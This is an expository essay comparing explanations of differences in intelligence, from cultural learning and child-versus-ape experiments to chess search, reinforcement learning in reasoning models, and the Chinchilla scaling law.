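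Larger groups are less likely to lose skills. If only three people in each generation try to learn boat-building, with 95 per cent accuracy per step, there is about a one-in-four chance that all three will fail and the skill will disappear. With 20 learners, that would happen about once in 7,000 generations. More accurate copying also helps a small group keep its skills. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance that all three learners would fail is only 0.6 per cent.

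Copying preserves a skill but doesn't improve it. *Cumulative Culture*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that improvements spread because people tend to copy whoever seems most successful. If a builder happens to make a faster boat, others copy that builder rather than one whose boat leaks.

Henrich and Muthukrishna describe laboratory experiments that test part of this. People learned to tie rock-climbing knots or to recreate a picture with photo-editing software, then passed on their skills to the next "generation" of participants. Some participants had more teachers from the previous generation than others did. By the last generation, the worst performer with many teachers was better than the best performer with few. Both groups included naturally gifted knot-tiers, so talent does not explain the gap. Because the experimenters controlled the number of teachers, this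 is good evidence that having more teachers improved people's skill at the task they learned, but nobody showed that it made them better at anything else.

More contact does not always help. If everyone copies the same early success, they may neglect an alternative that would eventually have been better. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 but largely vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

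### Tools for thinking

Some inherited tools change what a person can do in their head. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A shepherd with more number words can count 23 sheep in the morning, remember a single word all day, and notice in the evening if a sheep is missing. Without the words, the shepherd would have to recognise every animal or keep some other record.

Writing helps in a similar way. Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 296 on paper only has to multiply two digits at a time and remember what to carry, because the paper stores everything else. The person's information capacity hasn't changed, but the task uses less of it. Such methods are hard to invent but fairly easy to learn. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, they let primary-school children solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the smartest people in earlier societies.

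School also raises scores on intelligence tests. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a 2018 meta-analysis which concluded that education is the most consistent and durable method yet found for doing so. But in many small communities, where children learn to find their way through forests or deserts by going on long trips for food, those who attend school often develop this ability less.

Henrich and Muthukrishna call people "smarter" if they are better at meeting the challenges of their own society. This standard is easier to meet than the word suggests, because a culture both sets the challenges and trains people to meet them. People who are smarter in this sense may not do better on tasks from other societies.

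### A person's ability or a population's

A population can build an airliner even if none of its members could build one alone. Culture explains very well why humans have airliners and chimpanzees do not, but that is a difference between populations. Culture doesn't explain why one human working alone would probably beat a chimpanzee at an unfamiliar puzzle.

Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. The railway may have put inventors in contact with more ideas, or brought more inventors to the county, but it didn't improve anyone's brain. An inventor who moved somewhere isolated might well produce fewer patents without becoming less intelligent.

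Number words are different, because someone who has learned to count can still count when alone. Culture therefore explains an individual's ability only through what that individual has learned. In studies in the United States and China, adults failed to separate what they understood themselves from what somebody else in their group understood.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

An animal that can't learn from others gains little from a culture's knowledge. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special social skills for this kind of learning, that these skills appear early in childhood, and that most other human advantages develop from them. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared this hypothesis with the view that humans simply have more general intelligence. The general intelligence view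 predicts that young children should outperform apes by similar amounts on physical and social problems, while the cultural hypothesis predicts that they should be ahead mainly on social ones.

The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. The children and apes all did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

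| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Spatial memory | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a reward as it changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
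| Relative numbers | Pick the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Pick the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Use a sound to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Use a change in appearance to find a reward | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Reach a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Tell working tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **All social tasks** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |
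| Social learning | Solve a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Gesture to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Suit a gesture to the other's attention | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

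Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural hypothesis and give no support to the general one. But they noted that children also beat both ape species on the noise, shape and tool-properties tasks, so humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts.

The overall averages depend heavily on a few trials. They give equal weight to three groups of physical tasks (space, quantities and causality) and three groups of social tasks (social learning, communication and understanding other minds). Social learning had just three trials, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the children's social lead over chimpanzees. Tool use had one trial, and without it the children would have led the chimpanzees by about five points on the physical tasks.

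Guessing also makes differences look smaller, because lucky guesses raise the scores of those who know less, as in the pigeons' picture test. When a reward is under one of two cups, a 40-point difference in knowledge produces only a 20-point difference in scores. Some success by chance was possible on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social tasks.

The subjects' ages further weaken the case against general intelligence. A two-year-old who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical problems may well have learned faster, as the theory that humans have more information capacity predicts. The results still show that children's advantage on social problems is already large when their advantage on physical problems is small or absent.

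### Human testers and sheltered apes

de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the social tests favoured children. A member of their own species tested them, a parent sat with them, and they could follow spoken instructions. The apes were alone and had to interpret the behaviour of another species. Herrmann's team replied in the same exchange that most of these conditions were the same in the physical tests, where the children did not do better overall. They had also measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes.

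Familiarity with human habits is harder to dismiss, because it should help with a pointing finger much more than with a stick. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) mainly object that researchers compare children who have seen people point every day with apes who have seen it far less, and then attribute the difference to evolution. In one earlier study of pointing, two of the apes had grown up with people and did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of the other apes.

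Copying seems to be a more robust difference between humans and other apes. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reviews experiments that answered several objections to this claim. Apes did not copy the details of actions even when the demonstrator was a trained ape, and children still copied when they were behind bars. Kalan, who studies wild apes, and Tennie, who studies captive ones, consider the wider question of what apes can copy unsettled.

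Later studies have repeated parts of the 2007 comparison. Wobber et al. (2014) followed the development of children, chimpanzees and bonobos, and found that children differed from the apes more in social than in physical skills. But in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either all these animals are about equally capable, or the tests are too coarse to separate them. If the tests are too coarse, the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak evidence that their physical abilities are equal.

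### The puzzle box

Herrmann's tasks measured what individuals could do alone or with an experimenter. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) studied whether solutions would build up within a group. The puzzle box had three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The children, aged three and four, received stickers of increasing size, and the animals received carrot, then apple, then grapes.

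| Group | Number tested | Hours with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 22, then 18 a year later | 53 | 2 | 0 |

In each of four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to open all three stages. The other chimpanzees did not do much better with her as a model.

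The children treated the box as a shared activity. They gave one another 23 pieces of direct instruction, such as "push that button there", and 215 stickers. No chimpanzee or capuchin did anything equivalent. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or stickers or had mostly copied what they saw, while none of these applied to seven of the eight children who solved nothing. Dean and colleagues concluded that knowledge accumulates through teaching, imitation and generosity together. They found no evidence for several other explanations, including that thieves discourage inventors and that dominant animals keep others away from the box.

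The correlations among the children are weaker evidence than the gap between species, because children in a group with one very able member would receive more advice and more stickers, and would also have more chances to watch the box being opened. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been as easy-going if they had been working for sweets instead of stickers.

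A more serious problem is that the original experiment did not include children working alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* adds this comparison and reports that children can reach the third stage without any social support. Some of the gap between children and chimpanzees may therefore come from individual problem-solving.

Other animals can also learn skills from one another that they fail to invent. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave chimpanzees a box for three months, and none of them opened it. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to open it. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result in insects.

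Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans. They think human culture stands out because it is open-ended. That may be a better description of the difference, but it does not explain why a chimpanzee tradition stops growing while human technology keeps growing. More accurate copying, larger memories and language could each be part of the reason.

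### Apes raised by people

The ideal experiment would raise a human without culture and an ape with it, but raising a human that way would be unethical. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised without culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Joseph, a deaf boy without language whom Sacks described, is only a partial case because he still lived among people and their tools.

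Enculturated apes are raised by humans in a human environment, often with training in language or other skills. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, found that these apes did better than apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory conditions, especially at communication. Their scores were very similar to those of the two-year-old children in Herrmann's 2007 experiment. This is the best evidence that upbringing caused much of the gap in social skills between apes and children in that experiment.

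Upbringing may affect tool use too. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* cites a study in which enculturated chimpanzees were better than others at choosing a rake that would work. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* describes four captive chimpanzees that watched a person make and use sharp stone flakes but never made or used any themselves. Enculturated apes in earlier studies had succeeded, although some had received direct training as well as demonstrations.

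These apes have not become more intelligent in every respect. The psychologist Sally Boysen says in Live Science's *Human Nature Rubs Off on Chimps* that her enculturated chimpanzees would struggle if released into an African forest, where wild chimpanzees know which foods to eat and how to get them. The benefits of a human upbringing also seem limited, since apes' utterances remain very short even after years of language training.

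### Brain or culture

Suppose, for illustration, that an adult's ability equals how well its brain learns multiplied by how much there is to learn from its culture. An ape brain counts as 1 and a human brain as 4, while ape culture counts as 2 and human culture as 10.

| | Ape culture | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Ape brain** | 2 | 10 |
| **Human brain** | 8 | 40 |

An ordinary human is 38 points ahead of an ordinary ape. The human is 30 points ahead of an enculturated ape, so the brain seems to account for about four-fifths of the gap. But the human is also 32 points ahead of a human raised among apes, so culture seems to account for even more. The two shares add up to more than the whole, as they did for memory and speed in the invented programs, so there is no single answer to whether the gap is due to brain or culture.

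Culture and the brain are even harder to separate over evolutionary time. In the computer models that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, a larger brain can store more of what others know, and a growing stock of knowledge makes a larger brain worth the energy it uses. If humans evolved this way, large brains and extensive culture each helped produce the other.

Whether the effects of brain and culture multiply is an empirical question. If a human upbringing added the same amount to any ape or child, the gap between an ape and a child raised in the same home would stay constant as they grew up. If the effects multiply, the gap should widen the more there is to learn. Researchers who compared the language progress of a bonobo and a child found a widening gap, but a single pair cannot settle the question.

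## Search during the task and knowledge stored beforehand

A child who knows the multiplication tables remembers at once that 7 × 8 is 56, while one who doesn't can still work it out by adding up seven eights. Harder problems usually require both remembering and working things out. A chess player, for example, examines possible moves during the game and judges positions using what they already know. So one mind may outperform another because it examines more possibilities, or because it knows better which ones are worth examining.

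### Why search is expensive

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. Looking two moves ahead therefore means examining about 900 lines of play. Looking three moves ahead means examining about 27,000, and four means about 810,000. As in the seating problem, faster hardware helps little, because each further move multiplies the work by about 30.

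Better judgement can replace some of this depth. A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops early and estimates who is winning, a step called evaluation. Suppose a trap wins a rook on the fourth move. A program that only counts pieces has to search 810,000 lines to detect the trap, while one that can detect it after two moves has to search only 900. Even if the second program spends 900 times as long on each position, it finishes in the same time.

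A program can also use knowledge to choose which moves to examine. If it considers only the three most promising moves in each position, it can look 12 moves ahead by examining 531,441 lines (3¹²), fewer than the 810,000 the full search needs to look four moves ahead. But it will miss the best move whenever that move is not among the three. A safer method, alpha-beta pruning, abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative. This never changes the result, and a program that always tries the best moves first needs to examine only 1,799 of the 810,000 lines.

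### Game programs

In 2017 DeepMind tested its chess program AlphaZero against another program, Stockfish 8. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero still won convincingly, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) credits it with better judgement of long-term advantages. In the simplified example, examining 875 times as many positions lets a program look about two moves further ahead.

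AlphaZero's neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish's hand-written rules did, so AlphaZero did not necessarily do less computation. The two programs also differed in almost every other respect. Later versions of Stockfish allow a closer comparison because they kept much of the program and added a neural network for evaluation. *Neural Networks for Chess* compares how several versions evaluated a key position from the match, in which AlphaZero was a pawn down. Versions 8 and 11, without the network, searched about 7.5 million positions a second and gave Black a slight advantage. Version 12, with the network, searched only about 4.6 million and rated the position equal, as did version 14. The older versions' faster search did not lead to the same evaluation as the newer versions', though one position cannot show which version plays better.

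*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 versions of an AlphaZero-style program to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The versions differed in network size and training time, and Jones varied how much each one searched before a move. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much computation in training could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much computation during the game. This trade-off held until the program was examining only one position per move.

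Whether more training or more search takes less total computation depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose one version takes 1,000 units of computation to train and 15 units per game, and an equally strong one takes 10,000 to train and 1 per game. The second uses less in total only if it plays at least 643 games. Training takes so much computation because it has to prepare the program for every position it might meet, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one.

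The knowledge in these programs comes from search. AlphaZero's search improves on the moves its network first suggests, and training then adjusts the network to suggest what the search found. Later, the network can immediately suggest a move that the program previously needed search to find. Hanson defines a smarter system as one that does more with fixed resources. Since training stores the results of earlier searches, those resources should include the computation used in training as well as during the task.

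### Chess masters

Human players examine far fewer positions than any of these programs, so they must rely more on what they know. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters found better moves than strong amateurs but did not look much further ahead.

De Groot also found that the best players could reconstruct a position after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test in 1973. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could place about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so a larger memory alone could not explain it. They proposed that masters recognise thousands of familiar groups of pieces, and that these groups bring suitable moves to mind. Later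 experiments found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar groups occur by chance.

Years of practice could improve both a player's memory for positions and their choice of moves, so good memory does not prove that these patterns produce good moves. Games with little time to think provide better evidence. When the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, he had much less time to search but could still use his knowledge. Fernand Gobet and Simon found that his results were only about 100 rating points below his usual level.

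Search still matters. De Groot compared players who were all strong, and such a comparison can easily miss the effect of an ability they all have. Later studies found that better players do search more deeply when a position requires it.

### Habits that make training work

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, often using thousands of tokens, and then answer. This gives them more computation per problem and lets them reuse earlier results, as a person does when multiplying on paper. They can also try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, so part of their search takes place in the text.

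Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning or distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

The same reinforcement learning can help one base model much more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama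 about 30 per cent.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained Llama on a small set of worked examples containing these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with wrong final answers helped as much as those with correct answers. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help, and Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent.

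This explanation of a difference between two minds is unusually good because the habits differed before training, the researchers could identify them in the text without looking at the scores, and changing them closed the gap. But the experiment explains why Llama learned less, not why reasoning models in general outperform their base models, and trial and error helps more in Countdown than in many other tasks.

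Making a model larger does not necessarily give it the habits. Gandhi and colleagues found that even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) seldom backtracked. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary chat models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models led at every size in the three habits that their training had strengthened most.

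### Steering a base model

Perhaps a base model can already carry out the steps of good reasoning but does not know when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models:

1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result.
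2. For each kind, they found a pattern that made the base model reason in that way when they added it to the model's internal activity.
3. They let the base model solve new problems. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which pattern to add.

For the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this steering affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens but closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems. In the largest of these pairs, the base model solved 69.5 per cent of a set of school problems without steering and 95.5 per cent with it, while the reasoning model solved 97.2 per cent. For the four distilled models, steering closed only 11 per cent of the gap.

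Venhoff and colleagues also ran control tests on two of the pairs. Steering with random patterns made the base model perform worse than no steering. Steering with real patterns of a randomly chosen kind closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, compared with about 77 per cent for the full method. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, and that distillation adds new ones.

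The first conclusion is well supported for these models, but the base model still needed the reasoning model to choose when to use each step. Seeing which step comes next is surely part of mathematical ability, since a student who can do every step of a proof but never sees which one comes next cannot prove the theorem. The conclusion about distillation is weaker, because the method may have failed to find the right patterns in those models.

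*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also tests letting a reasoning model guide its base model, using 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The table shows how often each version was right in a single attempt.

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
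| Base model, with the reasoning model's token where their first choices differed | 18.4% |
| Reasoning model | 19.3% |

The reasoning model often began with "Alright" and wrote "Wait" before checking its work. Copying "Alright" helped a little, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made results worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Almost all of the gain came from borrowing the right tokens at the right places. The borrowed tokens made up about 4 per cent of the text, but each one changed what the base model wrote next, and the solutions became nearly twice as long.

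Using more computation while answering can also replace some training, as it does in Hex. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a slower way to sample text from a base model without further training, and reports results about as good as those from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

### One attempt or many

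Comparisons of single attempts cannot show whether a base model is unable to solve a problem or just solves it rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave models many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

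> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

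An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 99.5% |
| Trained | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

Training has made success on problem 1 almost certain and success on problem 2 impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the results of Yue and colleagues this way. Yue and colleagues themselves conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions more efficiently but does not add new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts each had.

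Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' success when they are given many attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model led at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Guessing therefore probably explains only part of their success in mathematics, and it doesn't explain why they caught up in programming.

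The losses may also come from training for too long on the wrong problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can barely raise that near-certain chance, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

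When they instead trained the model only on problems it had just failed eight times in a row, it outperformed its base model on difficult tests even with 256 attempts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and that the usual way of training hides some of the gain.

The length of each attempt matters too. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models given further reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they were trained from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from whether the models finished before the limit. On problems where the further training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44 per cent at that limit and the trained models scored 68 per cent. When the original models could write 64,000 tokens, they scored 80 per cent on the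 same problems.

When the original models already had enough room to finish their answers, the further training mostly made them right more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. Problems they had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain on any test.

### Whether training adds an ability

It is hard to know what a commercial base model has learned from its enormous training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of this length but did not help them solve more within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve occasionally,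 did increase the number they solved within 128 attempts. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps, which they had almost never solved.

Occasional success matters because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with a puzzle in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works, but the player should switch to another tool if it keeps failing. The model made a group of attempts at each training problem. A training run had about an even chance of teaching the model to switch when the expected number of groups with a successful switch was about 35. When the model had rarely seen anyone switch, no run of normal length taught it to switch, but 15 of 20 runs with four to eight times as much training did.

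In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, it never tried that tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had strengthened a general habit of switching, and so the model gained an ability on an obstacle where that habit had never succeeded. This can fairly be described as a new ability or as an old one made more reliable.

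Training can also help models combine skills, although the evidence is mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles that had more numbers and puzzles whose solutions took unfamiliar forms. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

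*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for a model that looks up information over many steps. After training, the model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. The base model might still have solved the same problems with more attempts, since base models in mathematics often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with trained ones.

Counting failures can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Yue and colleagues note that even a program picking tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. Training therefore adds almost nothing if attempts are unlimited, much as Deutsch's argument from universality leaves few differences between minds with unlimited time. But the differences are enormous under realistic limits. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt has better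 than even odds of succeeding within seven attempts, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance needs nearly 700 million attempts for even odds.

For the reasoning models in these experiments, most of the gain came from making existing abilities more reliable. This is still a gain in intelligence as Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, defined it: how fully a system uses the knowledge it has. Reliability also matters in practice, because extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A programmer can test 256 versions of a program, but 256 different diagnoses don't help a patient unless someone can tell which one is correct.

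## Size, data and training method in language models

Base models differ greatly before any reinforcement learning begins. Their developers choose how many parameters a model has, how much text it learns from and how it is trained. They can change one of these, retrain the model and compare the results. This makes causes much easier to test in small models than in animals or people, but large models cost so much to train that developers seldom train one twice.

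### How error depends on size and data

During training, a base model repeatedly estimates how likely each possible next token is in a real text. Its error is called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 is about what a model would get by dividing the probability equally among seven tokens, one of which is correct.

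A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss at the end of training.
- **N** is the number of parameters.
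- **D** is the number of tokens of text the model sees in training.
- **E** is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. They estimated it at 1.69.
- **A** and **α** determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size. They estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34.
- **B** and **β** determine how much loss comes from limited training. They estimated B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

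With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term, A/N^α, by 21 per cent, and doubling the text cuts the data term, B/D^β, by 18 per cent. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer who doubles a model's size on a fixed budget has to halve its training text.

### Why Chinchilla beat Gopher

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times as much computation train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three learned from about 300 billion tokens. Comparing these models could not show how much the amount of text mattered, because it hardly varied.

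Hoffmann's team at DeepMind predicted that DeepMind could have trained a better model than Gopher with the same amount of computation by using fewer parameters and more text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
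| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Gopher still scored higher than Chinchilla in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of the BIG-bench tasks. But almost any reasonable weighting of all the tasks would rank Chinchilla higher.

The formula also gives a loss for two models that DeepMind did not train.

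| | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **70 billion parameters** | 2.025 | 1.937 (Chinchilla) |
| **280 billion parameters** | 1.993 (Gopher) | 1.905 |

Giving the model four times as many parameters lowers the loss by about 0.03 in either column, while training it on the extra text lowers the loss by about 0.09 in either row. Size had been a reasonable explanation of why some earlier models beat others, but it cannot explain why Chinchilla beat Gopher, because Gopher was the larger model.

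Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. According to the formula, 1 per cent more text would have reduced its loss about four times as much as 1 per cent more parameters, for the same increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace Kaplan's advice partly to the training schedule in his experiments. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model's parameters early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took some of their measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large. Models that had seen little text therefore looked worse than they would have if the schedule had matched the amount of text. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and trends among very small models don't continue exactly among larger ones.

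The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is imperfect because DeepMind changed other things too. For Chinchilla, it used a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, divided text into tokens slightly differently and mixed its sources in different proportions. When the researchers tested the new procedure separately, it improved a model with 680 million parameters, so it may account for some of Chinchilla's lead. Chinchilla also used about 17 per cent more computation than Gopher, by the rough formula, but using that much more computation to train Gopher on extra text would have closed less than a fifth of the predicted gap.

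Experiments on smaller models gave a cleaner comparison. With equal computation, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann's team recommended, beat one of 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan's method gave. Together with the 400 other runs, this is strong evidence that the balance between model size and amount of training text explains most of Chinchilla's advantage.

The exact constants are less certain. Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget in three ways. Their fitted formula gave 40 billion parameters, while the other two methods gave nearly 70 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from a published graph and found constants that agree better with the other two methods. The new constants still predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but they reduce the gap in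 loss from 0.057 to about 0.026.

Hoffmann's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss with a fixed *training* budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than this, because a small model needs less computation each time somebody uses it. As with the Hex programs, the best balance depends on how much work the model will do after training.

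### Skills learned in order of frequency

A scaling law only describes how a language model's loss falls as its parameter count grows. It doesn't explain why the loss falls or identify which abilities the model will gain when it does.

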